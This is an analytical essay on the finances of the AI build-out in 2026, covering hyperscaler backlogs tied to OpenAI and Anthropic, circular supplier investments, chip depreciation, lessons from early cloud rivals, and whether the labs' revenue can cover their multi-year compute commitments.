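In AWS's early years, Amazon mostly had to guess how many servers customers would want. Hyperscalers now build largely to fill signed orders, which they report as a backlog, the value of contracted services they have not yet delivered. AWS's backlog was about $19 billion at the end of 2018, or nine months of sales. By September 2026 it was $578 billion, more than three years of sales at the current rate.

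Much of the new cloud backlog comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*, quotes a report by The Information from that spring that the two labs' contracts made up about half of the backlog of the four largest US cloud companies. The labs supplied about half of AWS's backlog, and Anthropic alone supplied more than 40% of Google's. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's, according to *Microsoft’s Cloud Backlog Hits $625B With 45% Tied to OpenAI* (2026). AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts the face value of Oracle's contract with OpenAI at about $300 billion, which would be up to 47% of Oracle's backlog.

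The table shows these shares alongside the companies' spending plans. The backlogs for autumn 2025 come from S&P Global (2025), and those for mid-2026 from the companies' own reports. The labs' shares are estimates from the first half of 2026, except the share for Oracle, which is calculated from the contract's face value.

| Company | Capital expenditure, 2026 | Backlog, autumn 2025 | Backlog, mid-2026 | Labs' share of backlog |
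|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | $220bn | $200bn | $496bn | About half |
| Alphabet (Google Cloud) | About $200bn | $155bn | $514bn | Over 40%, Anthropic alone |
| Microsoft | About $175bn | $392bn | $678bn | About 45%, OpenAI alone |
| Oracle | About $70bn, year to May 2027 | $455bn | $638bn | Up to 47%, OpenAI alone |
| Meta | Up to $145bn | – | – | – |

The four backlogs nearly doubled in about nine months, from $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion. Most of Microsoft's increase came from OpenAI. Without OpenAI, Microsoft's backlog would have grown 25% in the year to June. The venture investor Tunguz estimates in *microsoft resells the frontier* that OpenAI supplied about $220 billion of the roughly $310 billion Microsoft added.

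A signed order is better than a guess, and this helps the hyperscalers' side of the comparison. But these orders are a good deal softer than their size suggests. The most useful reading of them comes from MZ (2026), a newsletter writer who spent nine years at Microsoft, mostly selling Azure, its cloud service, and who owns Microsoft shares. Amazon publishes the average remaining life of its AWS contracts, weighted by value. In June 2025 that was 4.0 years on $195 billion, and in June 2026 it was 6.4 years on $496 billion. The $301 billion added over the year must therefore have an average life of about

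(496 × 6.4 − 195 × 4.0) ÷ 301 ≈ 8 years.

If a customer uses a ten-year contract evenly, its average life is five years. An average of eight means the customer plans to use very little at first and much more near the end. MZ calculates that usage under a ten-year contract would have to grow about 61% a year to produce that average, with only about 0.5% of the total falling in the first year. The estimate depends on how the older contracts ran down, but the average stays near seven years even under harsh assumptions.

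Amazon doesn't have to buy chips today for work due in 2034, so it can still buy fewer if the labs falter. But it can't count on the revenue, because most of the labs' payments are due too far in the future for anyone to forecast the labs' sales by then.

Customers have paid little of the money in advance, either. Amazon's total balance of customer prepayments, including Prime memberships, was $24.9 billion in June, equal to 5% of the AWS backlog. Oracle is an exception, as many of its large AI customers have paid for chips up front or supplied their own, according to Aesop Academy (2026). Microsoft said in its filing for the last quarter of 2025 that estimating its backlog involves judging the "potential renegotiation of commitments", wording it had not used before.

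The labs account for a smaller share of the clouds' current revenue than of their order books. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the September quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. That figure includes OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments and its computing bills. OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI business is much larger, at around 70% by an estimate reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026).

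Smaller suppliers have less other revenue to rely on. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, not the $70 billion in circulation. The reason given for the gap was a difference in how OpenAI and Anthropic count marketplace sales. Cape Fear Advisors records that shares in the AI cloud company CoreWeave fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%. Early AWS served many small customers, and news about one of them could not have moved its suppliers' shares this much.

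### Who pays

AWS could draw on Amazon's other income, and even its largest cash shortfall was small next to Amazon's reserves. Amazon's managers could also see what each server earned, and they could keep going without persuading anyone outside the company.

On funding, the comparison fails badly for OpenAI, which has no parent company with a retail business to support it, as AWS did. Its reported cash burn for 2026, $45 billion, is nearly as large as the annualized revenue it reported in September. It has to raise that money from investors, who can change their minds and who set the price. Anthropic is in a stronger position, since it came close to breaking even in 2026 and has raised far more than it is losing. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are closest to the early AWS, because advertising revenue can cover the cost of their mistakes.

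Even the parent companies now need outside financing. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by issuing shares in June 2026, and Oracle planned to raise about $40 billion in debt and equity to help fund about $70 billion of capital expenditure in one year. Amazon also used outside financing, on a smaller scale, when it leased servers for AWS.

### When the supplier is also an investor

Several of the labs' investors also sell them computing power. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and rents it servers. Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic and supply much of its compute. Nvidia has invested in both labs and sells chips to their suppliers. Critics call this circular funding, because the money a supplier invests comes back to it as revenue.

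Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab, and the lab spends the $10 billion on that company's servers, which cost $6 billion to provide. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of operating profit. Its cash position is

−$10 billion + $10 billion − $6 billion = −$6 billion.

In effect, the company has swapped $6 billion of computing for a stake in the lab. This is a reasonable investment if the stake keeps its value, but if the lab fails, the company writes off $10 billion of shares, turning its $4 billion profit into a $6 billion loss. Until then, its accounts show a growing business, and other investors may take that growth as evidence of demand and pay for more data centres.

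Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent did something similar in the late 1990s. They lent money to new phone companies to buy their equipment, and many of those borrowers went bankrupt after 2000. The AI suppliers mostly hold shares in the labs instead of loans. The labs don't have to repay that money, but the suppliers would be last in line to be paid if a lab collapsed.

The dispute is about how much of the clouds' growth would disappear without this money. According to MZ, commentators including Zitron argue that the labs lack real end customers, so cloud growth that rests on the labs is not robust. One widely quoted figure has OpenAI supplying 69% of the growth in Microsoft's main cloud segment in 2025. MZ traced it to a division of OpenAI's reported payments to Microsoft in 2025 by the segment's growth:

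$17.2 billion ÷ $24.8 billion ≈ 69%.

The numerator counts OpenAI's whole bill as growth, even though OpenAI already paid Microsoft billions in 2024. MZ estimates that OpenAI supplied between 20% and 46% of the growth in Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June 2026. The range is wide because Microsoft published no figure for the year before. For Google Cloud, MZ gets 40% to 53%, based on an estimate by the bank UBS of the labs' share of revenue. So the critics exaggerated about Microsoft but may be close to right about Google.

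Bob Evans, a cloud-industry columnist, goes further in *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion* (2026) and dismisses talk of a bubble because each hyperscaler has a wide range of customers. That is true of their current sales but hard to reconcile with their order backlog, since two labs account for half its value.

The share of a lab's spending that its own customers cover is a better test of whether the demand is real. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's customers covered about 96 cents of each dollar it spent. For OpenAI, the figure was 38 cents in 2025 and about 45 cents in the first quarter of 2026. Investors funded the rest, except for costs that needed no cash, such as pay in shares. Demand from Anthropic therefore comes mostly, if indirectly, from businesses that use Claude, while more than half of OpenAI's spending in those periods depended on investors' willingness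 to keep funding it.

Only some of those investors were suppliers. Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, far more than it had invested since the partnership began, so most of that money came from elsewhere. Amazon's deal with OpenAI is more circular, since Amazon may invest up to about half of what OpenAI has promised to spend with it. OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That is about two months of bills at the September rate, which is slow but not a sign of distress.

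AWS had a milder version of the same weakness. Many of its early customers were start-ups spending venture capital, and it lost some of that revenue as start-ups failed. But Amazon had not funded most of them, and losing any one of them did the company little harm.

### How long the equipment lasts

One argument for patience is that the assets last. Few people dispute Jassy's estimate that data centres last 30 years or more. The disagreement is about his estimate of five or six years for chips and servers, which account for most of the spending. According to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, about 75% of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the September quarter went on short-lived equipment, up from 50% a year earlier.

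Throughout the build-out of 2013 to 2018, Amazon assumed that its servers would last three years. It raised that to four years in 2020, five in 2022 and six in 2024. Then, from January 2025, it cut the assumed life of some servers and networking equipment back to five years because, it said, technology was changing faster, especially in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to its depreciation for 2025. In the same month Meta, which like Amazon is one of the largest buyers of AI chips, went the other way. It lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years and expected this to cut its depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

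The argument became public in November 2025, when Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits. He argued that it made no sense for them to assume longer lives for their chips when Nvidia was releasing new ones every year or two. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because that is how long they use them, and that chips it released in 2020 were still heavily used and profitable. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that answer. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had joked in March 2025 that once its newest chips were shipping in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the previous generation.

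Microsoft spent about $34 billion on short-lived equipment in its latest quarter, or about $136 billion a year at that pace. Spread over six years, a year's purchases add $22.6 billion to annual depreciation. Spreading them over three years would double that, and the extra $22.6 billion a year is about 12% of Microsoft's operating income at its current rate.

If a company buys the same amount of equipment every year, depreciating it over six years eventually produces the same annual charge as depreciating it over three, because six overlapping batches at a sixth of their cost add up to the same amount as three batches at a third. The six-year assumption inflates profit while purchases are growing, as they are now.

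How much the chips earn in their later years matters more than the accounting. Amazon told investors in July that its servers break even in under three years, on contracts of five years or more, according to a summary of the call by the software company VectorShift. Suppose a server costs $100 and brings in $34 a year after running costs. It has earned $102 after three years and $170 after five, so nearly all the profit comes in the fourth and fifth years. If a newer chip makes the server worthless after three years, Amazon makes almost no profit.

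A five-year contract makes the customer bear the risk that the chips become outdated, because the customer has to keep paying the old price for them. This protects the chips' owner only if the customer can pay, and for much of this capacity the customer is an AI lab. How long the chips keep earning revenue therefore depends largely on how long the labs stay solvent.

The evidence from 2026 so far favours longer useful lives for chips. Jassy says customers take capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it, and Anthropic paid more for short-term compute in the third quarter than under its multi-year contracts. When computing is this scarce, old chips stay in use. But prices during a shortage are weak evidence of what a four-year-old chip would earn after it ends, and four big builders are trying to end it. AWS bought cheaper equipment that changed more slowly and assumed it would last only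 three years, so its first build-out had a margin of safety that the current one lacks.

The comparison fails on how long the assets last. AWS's investors owned servers that stayed useful after they had been fully depreciated. An AI model has a shorter life than the chips it runs on. GPT-5, for example, was OpenAI's newest main model for only a few months. Investors in a lab own a lead over its rivals, and the models behind that lead are soon replaced.

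### What the money buys

If an AWS customer failed in 2014, Amazon rented its servers to another, often within the hour. A hyperscaler that lost a lab as a customer could do the same with standard Nvidia chips, provided that someone else still wanted them at a decent price. Having many customers protects a cloud provider when they fail for unrelated reasons, but the two labs sell similar products to similar buyers, so whatever ruined one would probably hurt the other and reduce demand for AI computing generally.

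Specialised chips are harder to reassign to new customers. OpenAI has agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and Anthropic up to five, according to Amazon's first-quarter results. Most AI software runs on Nvidia's chips, so a new customer would have to adapt its software to use Trainium. In return, Amazon avoids Nvidia's prices, and Jassy expects Trainium to save tens of billions of dollars a year in capital expenditure once it is widely used.

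Training a model, by contrast, is research that a lab has to repeat to stay in business. AWS also spent heavily on developing new services, but those services lasted. Amazon still earns money from its early work on S3, its original storage service, while no lab earns much from a model it trained in 2023.

A lab's inference capacity, like AWS's cloud, serves many customers at different hours. The lab can use the quiet hours for training, whereas AWS had to find outside buyers for them. If most of Anthropic's compute bill goes on research, as the higher estimates of its margin imply, it has a large block of work that it can schedule around its customers' busy periods. This should let a lab keep rented machines busier than most cloud customers could. All this supports the comparison with AWS, but only for the part of the spending that serves users.

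### Seven years and a few months

Bezos said AWS had a seven-year head start before like-minded competitors arrived. Microsoft had announced a rival platform by 2008, but AWS stayed well ahead for much longer. During those years AWS could cut prices on its own schedule, learn how to run data centres cheaply, and gain customers whose data and software became awkward to move.

No AI lab has had a head start like AWS's. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and had capable competitors within months. Jassy now expects six to eight comparable frontier models to coexist within two or three years, with most large companies using several of them, sometimes in the same application. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since Amazon sells nearly all of them. Its marketplace, Bedrock, lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI beside cheaper Chinese ones. A customer who switches models there may have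 to rewrite and retest some instructions, but still buys from Amazon and is billed by it.

That weakens much of the case that the labs resemble AWS. AWS's customers found it expensive to leave, so low prices in one year led to revenue for many years afterwards. A lab that sells below cost to win customers may have to win them again when the next model comes out. Anthropic's existing customers have increased their spending enormously, which suggests that they are not leaving yet, but that evidence covers only one year of a boom.

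The hyperscalers no longer have the head start either. In the September quarter, Google Cloud's sales grew 103% (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026) and Azure's grew 48% to $33.2 billion (Xinhua, *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct*, 2026), while sales at AWS, the largest of the three, grew 39%. Yet AWS and Google Cloud both kept more than a third of their sales as operating profit. Three strong rivals with similar products have not competed their margins away, at least while capacity is short. This is the strongest evidence from the cloud's history for Amodei's view that three or four labs could also keep their margins. The evidence is weaker for the labs because their customers can switch more easily and because six to eight labs are competing, rather than three or four.

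### The clouds that did not win

People who compare AI labs to AWS picked the winner of its field after the result was known. The other companies that tried to build a public cloud had very different experiences.

Google's cloud business is the most instructive example. Alphabet did not publish the unit's profit or loss until February 2021, when it reported heavy losses. The unit includes office software such as Gmail for businesses. The table shows its results as first published, in billions of dollars.

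| Year | Sales | Operating result | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.8 | −4.3 | −74% |
| 2019 | 8.9 | −4.6 | −52% |
| 2020 | 13.1 | −5.6 | −43% |
| 2021 | 19.2 | −3.1 | −16% |
| 2022 | 26.3 | −3.0 | −11% |
| 2023 | 33.1 | 1.7 | 5% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 30.7 | 11.1 | 36% |

Google Cloud lost $20.7 billion over the five years to 2022, and had presumably lost money before that. Alphabet later moved some costs out of the unit, which reduced its reported 2022 loss to $1.9 billion. An accounting change contributed to the unit's first profit, $191 million in the first quarter of 2023. Alphabet had just lengthened the assumed life of its servers from four years to six, which cut the whole company's depreciation by almost $1 billion that quarter. Google Cloud's later profits are far too large for this change to explain.

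Google Cloud is a better precedent for the labs' defenders than AWS because it lost billions before becoming profitable. It lost 43 cents on each dollar of sales in 2020 and made 36 cents six years later. But Google could cover those losses with profits from its search engine. OpenAI's operating loss for 2025 alone, about $21 billion, was as large as all five years of Google Cloud's losses together, and OpenAI has no similar business to pay for it.

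Microsoft's Azure grew into the second-largest cloud business without outsiders being able to judge its finances. Azure launched in 2010, and for most of the next fifteen years Microsoft published its growth rates but not its revenue. Microsoft disclosed annual revenue of more than $75 billion for Azure in July 2025, and first reported Azure's revenue in dollars in an earnings statement in October 2026. It still doesn't publish Azure's profit separately, so nobody outside the company knows how long Azure lost money or how much it lost.

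Other companies gave up or fell far behind. HP closed its public cloud in January 2016, and Verizon closed most of its own that spring. Cisco promised in 2014 to invest $1 billion in a network of clouds, but shut the project in 2017. Rackspace, a hosting company that had been one of Amazon's best-known early rivals, stopped competing on price and sold itself to a private equity firm in 2016. IBM bought the hosting company SoftLayer for about $2 billion in 2013 and stayed in the market, but fell far behind. Oracle was also far behind until the AI labs' orders arrived.

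HP, Verizon, Cisco and IBM were large, profitable companies when they entered the cloud market, so having a rich parent company did not guarantee success. They were right that the market would be enormous, but this helped them little. Leaving was fairly cheap because they had built modestly and could sell or reuse much of what they owned. A lab that drops out will still owe for the capacity it has promised to buy.

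## Can revenue cover the computing capacity the labs have promised to buy?

Anthropic has committed to buy or lease about $900.9 billion of capacity, mostly computing, in the years to 2045, which is about 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI, whose revenue is smaller, expects to spend at least $750 billion on compute by the end of 2030. Neither lab has to pay the full amount at once, and Anthropic can get out of some of its contracts. To judge whether they can pay, we need to know how much falls due each year and how much revenue that would take.

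### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's $900.9 billion total comes from an amended prospectus of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic had left the total blank in October, so readers added up the parts and got different answers. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion, of which about 70%, or $441 billion, could not be cancelled. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added $417 billion of signed agreements to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted $475 billion of cloud purchases, or $750 billion with chip leases included. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.

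Most of these figures differ because they count different parts of the same filing. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), Anthropic had $265.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments at the end of June and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Agreements after June added about $245 billion. These amounts add up to $832 billion, but that total is too high because they overlap. Anthropic also kept the TPU estimate out of its table of commitments. The higher totals from November include deals signed in October.

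Anthropic has much more freedom under some of its largest cloud contracts than under others. The table combines the terms Zinner found in the October filing with the larger Google commitment in the November filing.

| Supplier | Amount | End date in the October filing | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
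| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft never delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes the first three at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it. The SpaceX figure of $120.5 billion is a maximum, but Kahn's article includes all of it in a total of "at least" $389.9 billion, which overstates the firm commitment.

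About $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion is due in the twelve months to September 2027, and $451.6 billion, which may include that $70.7 billion, is due before the end of 2030.

| Period | Committed payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $71bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3bn | $30bn |

Anthropic's compute cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $39 billion. Its commitments for the next twelve months alone are almost 80% larger than that.

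### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI has not published its contracts, so the figures come from the press, and they mix contracts with forecasts. The $665 billion that The Information reported early in 2026 counted purchase commitments. Two of the largest are an extra $250 billion with Microsoft, on a timetable neither company has disclosed, and $138 billion with Amazon over eight years, according to *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* (鲍 and 张), an article on a Chinese financial news site. With the Oracle contract, worth about $300 billion, the three total roughly $690 billion.

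OpenAI's forecasts of its total computing spending have changed a lot. In November 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. By July it had raised that target to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, found a figure of $856 billion in an investor presentation from the same month. 鲍 and 张 describe the $750 billion as cloud infrastructure, so the larger figure may include other computing costs.

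The totals changed partly because they cover different periods. Altman's figure averages $175 billion a year. The February target averages $120 billion if it covers 2026 to 2030, and the July presentation averages $171 billion. Measured by annual average, OpenAI cut its plans by about a third in February and had restored nearly all of the cut by July.

The sums announced for OpenAI's funding are a poor guide to what anyone will eventually pay. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion, which became a $30 billion purchase of shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). In August, Nvidia agreed to back the first phase of a data centre project in Ohio with as much as $105 billion. OpenAI can take up to about 8 gigawatts there, and the first 0.8 should come online by 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase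 of OpenAI Project* (2026).

### The break-even calculation

A lab breaks even when its revenue covers its compute bill and everything else. If the other costs take a share s of revenue, the revenue it needs is

required revenue = compute cost ÷ (1 − s).

Take Tully's $441 billion of non-cancellable contracts and spread it evenly over five years. That is about $88 billion a year. If other costs take a third of revenue, Anthropic needs

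$88.2 billion ÷ (1 − 1/3) ≈ $132 billion a year,

or nearly twice the $68 billion a year it was earning at its third-quarter pace.

The one-third share comes from Anthropic's second quarter, when compute took 48% of revenue and the adjusted margin was 19%, leaving 33% for other costs. That figure excludes stock-based pay and non-cash donations, which is reasonable for judging whether the company can pay its bills. The share was 27% in the third quarter. Including stock-based pay and donations, it was 43% in the second quarter and 45% in the third.

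The real schedule is lighter than the illustration in the first year and heavier afterwards. The table gives the yearly revenue needed to break even.

| Yearly compute bill | Other costs 27% | Other costs 33% | Other costs 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $71bn (year to September 2027) | $97bn | $106bn | $129bn |
| $88bn (five-year illustration) | $121bn | $132bn | $160bn |
| $117bn (October 2027 to December 2030) | $161bn | $176bn | $213bn |

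These figures assume that Anthropic buys no computing capacity beyond its commitments. It will probably buy more, since Mowshowitz expects it to need more and it spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter. But a company usually buys extra capacity because it has extra customers, whereas Anthropic must pay for its commitments even if the customers don't come.

The same method gives OpenAI a harder target. Spread over 2026 to 2030, $750 billion is $150 billion a year. With other costs at a third of revenue, OpenAI would need revenue averaging $225 billion a year, and its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. Investors can cover some of the gap. According to Stan, the July presentation projected a cash burn of $278 billion. If that covers the same years as the $856 billion of compute, customers would have to fund the remaining $578 billion,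 which would take about $867 billion of revenue over the five years. Starting from an assumed $40 billion in 2026, revenue would have to grow by about 78% a year and reach $400 billion in 2030.

Ordinary subscriptions could not raise $225 billion a year. Spread over the roughly 50 million people who paid for ChatGPT, that is $4,500 each, while a $20 monthly plan brings in $240 a year. OpenAI had more than 9 million paying business users in February, according to its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Most of the money would have to come from companies whose software uses the models heavily, or from advertising.

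### How fast Anthropic has to grow

Anthropic has a realistic chance of passing the first-year test. Its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, and revenue must grow about 19% a quarter to reach $106 billion in the year to September 2027. The required growth falls to 15% a quarter if other costs are 27% of revenue, and rises to 27% a quarter if they are 45%.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculated the company's total revenue over the next four quarters under two scenarios. If revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, the total is $193.6 billion. If growth keeps slowing as sharply as it did in the third quarter, to about 15%, then 5%, then 2%, the total is $81.7 billion. Assuming other costs are a third of revenue, Anthropic would have $58 billion left after paying for its committed compute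 in the first scenario and would be $16 billion short in the second.

The slow path is rather pessimistic, because one quarter's slowdown is weak evidence of a trend. In a middle case, if Anthropic's quarterly revenue keeps rising by $5.4 billion each quarter, as it did in the third, its revenue for the year totals $122 billion. That is enough at either of the two lower cost shares in the table, but not at 45%. Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline over time.

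A shortfall would not bankrupt the company quickly. Suppose revenue never grows again and stays at $67.8 billion a year, with other costs at a third. Two-thirds of revenue, or $45.2 billion, is then available for compute each year. Through the end of 2030 the shortfall is

($70.7 billion − $45.2 billion) + 3.25 × ($117.2 billion − $45.2 billion) ≈ $260 billion.

Anthropic's liquidity at the end of September and the proceeds of its November share sales come to about $264 billion. Even without growing, it could just about pay its committed bills to the end of 2030. After that, the existing commitments fall to about $30 billion a year, which its revenue would cover. If revenue fell by a third and stayed there, the money would run out around the spring of 2030, even if Anthropic cut its other costs in proportion.

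The calculation is generous in some respects. It counts an unused credit line as liquidity, and a company whose revenue has stopped growing would find it hard to borrow or sell more shares. Supplier financing would also become less certain. Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion to draw on through 2030 but can defer the part tied to revenue targets. Zinner reports that Anthropic has historically exceeded those targets, but it would be most likely to miss them if its revenue stalled, which is also when it would most need the money.

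### Price competition

The S-1 lists lower token prices among the risks to Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute. A price cut hurts less if customers respond by using more tokens.

Suppose Anthropic breaks even at $106 billion of revenue and then has to cut its prices by 20%. If usage stays the same, revenue falls by $21 billion. Anthropic has already committed to paying its compute bill, so nearly all of the $21 billion becomes a loss. To get the revenue back, it has to sell 25% more tokens.

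Serving those extra tokens may not cost much. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion, or about 15% of revenue, which matches SemiAnalysis's estimate of an 85% inference margin. At that rate, serving $106 billion of sales takes about $16 billion of compute, and 25% more usage raises that to about $20 billion. Anthropic could cover the extra $4 billion by shifting some of the capacity it has already paid for away from research. The $2.4 billion may leave out the cost of serving free users, which OpenAI appears to count under marketing. Even so, Anthropic seems able to absorb a price war if lower prices bring in more work, and likely to struggle otherwise.

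The third quarter's price cuts, after which revenue still rose, were a mild test, since they came to less than 4% of revenue.

### Customers who can leave

Many businesses that pay Anthropic by usage can use less or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion of future service, according to Kahn. That is 15% of the compute payments due in the year to September 2027 and about 1% of the total.

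Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering big customers lower token prices if they commit to multi-year minimum spending that they cannot cancel. This makes revenue more predictable but reduces the margin that has to pay for the compute.

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the third-quarter pace, each pays an average of about $3.4 billion a year. If one left, Anthropic would lose that revenue but save perhaps $0.5 billion a year in serving costs. It could survive that, and at 15% growth a quarter it would replace the revenue in about a month. Losing several at once would be more serious, and it could happen because software companies that resell Claude's abilities tend to compare the same rival models at the same time.

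Anthropic is more exposed to the cloud marketplaces, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft handle nearly half of its sales, or roughly $32 billion a year at the third-quarter pace. Because all three are also its suppliers, shareholders and rivals, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that they might keep scarce computing capacity for their own products and learn about its plans from its orders, according to Forlini.

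The marketplaces also affect the break-even directly, because their cut of each sale is one of Anthropic's other costs. If they raised their cut by five points on half of all sales, other costs would rise from 33% of revenue to about 36%, and the revenue needed in the year to September 2027 would rise modestly, from $106 billion to about $110 billion. A marketplace would do more damage if it began steering customers towards its own model, though Amazon and Google would then be undermining a company that owes them a combined $231 billion and in which both own shares.

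### Getting out of the contracts

If demand is lower than expected, the revenue Anthropic needs to break even depends on how much of the bill it can avoid. Cape Fear Advisors found that about $213.8 billion of the commitments are conditional or can be ended. Some depend on a supplier obtaining financing, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. Only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due before October 2027, so Anthropic can't avoid much of the first year's bill. If it avoided all the rest and the savings were spread evenly over time, the yearly bill from late 2027 to 2030 would drop from $117 billion to about $88 billion, and the revenue needed at a one-third share would drop from $176 billion to about $132 billion.

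Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up its SpaceX contract first. At full delivery the contract costs about $3.1 billion a month, more than any other named supplier's, and either side can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish in January and March 2027. Ending it would save Anthropic up to $37 billion a year. But most of the capacity that would replace it arrives later, so if demand stays strong, Anthropic may want to keep the contract, and SpaceX could still end it.

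In October, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is one of Anthropic's computing suppliers, wrote that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial income outside AI data centres. If he is right, some smaller suppliers will fail to build what they promised, and Anthropic would owe less but also have less to sell.

Anthropic has more control over the data centres it is organising for itself, under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. It secures the building and power first and orders the chips later, when it has a better idea of demand. Chips and related equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, according to Tully, so this postpones most of the spending. The power commitments are less flexible. Global Data Center Hub reports that some power and data centre agreements run for 20 years with prices that rise annually, while the leases on chips from Broadcom, which designs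 them, run for five. Some sites will burn natural gas, and Anthropic pays for the fuel with no cap on the cost.

A lab could also rent out capacity it doesn't need, as SpaceX does, but SpaceX gets a high price because computing capacity is scarce. If demand fell far enough to leave Anthropic with spare servers, its rivals would probably have some too, and Anthropic would have to rent out its servers for much less than it was paying for them.

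### When the labs expect to make a profit

At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic has to order capacity years before it knows its revenue, and that it plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it considers possible. At the end of that month, Anthropic had commitments of $54.6 billion in minimum purchases and $50.2 billion in leases that had not started. These commitments have since grown roughly ninefold in total, so either the company's low-growth scenario has become much more optimistic or it now accepts more risk. The first explanation is credible because revenue also grew greatly over the same period.

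The labs' forecasts, and those of outsiders, have a mixed record so far.

| Forecast | When made | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: first year without burning cash in 2027 (The Information) | Before 2026 | Cash surplus in the first half of 2026 |
| Anthropic: second-quarter operating profit of $559m (press reports) | Spring 2026 | Operating profit of $974m |
| Anthropic: "our losses will continue" (S-1) | October 2026 | Operating loss of $567m in the third quarter |
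| OpenAI: operating loss of about $74bn in 2028, profit in 2030 (The Wall Street Journal) | November 2025 | Compute forecast raised twice in 2026 |
| OpenAI: cash burn of $278bn (July presentation) | July 2026 | Press reports of $45bn burned in 2026 |
| HSBC, a bank: OpenAI unprofitable through 2030 and $207bn short of funds | November 2025 | Too early to test |

Anthropic beat its own forecasts twice. Augment Pulse, a newsletter for private-company investors, reported the $559 million projection in June and warned that later quarters might not be profitable. The third quarter was not. The sentence about continuing losses is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company about to sell shares has a strong legal reason to warn of everything that could go wrong.

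Some of the sceptics' numbers on Anthropic no longer hold up. In June PitchBook calculated that the company had "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital without generating any cumulative free cash flow. Anthropic had indeed generated none, but most of that capital was still in the bank. PitchBook's comparison between the labs holds up better. It put Anthropic at $0.37 of annualized revenue for each dollar of capital and OpenAI at $0.16.

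OpenAI's dates are harder to rely on because its spending plans keep changing. HSBC made its forecast in the same month that OpenAI set its 2030 target, and the two differ mainly in how quickly revenue grows. OpenAI has since raised its planned compute from $600 billion to $856 billion and, according to Stan, lowered its projected cash burn. Both can be true only if OpenAI now expects far more revenue than it did in February, but its annualized revenue in September was about $20 billion lower than the figure then circulating among investors.
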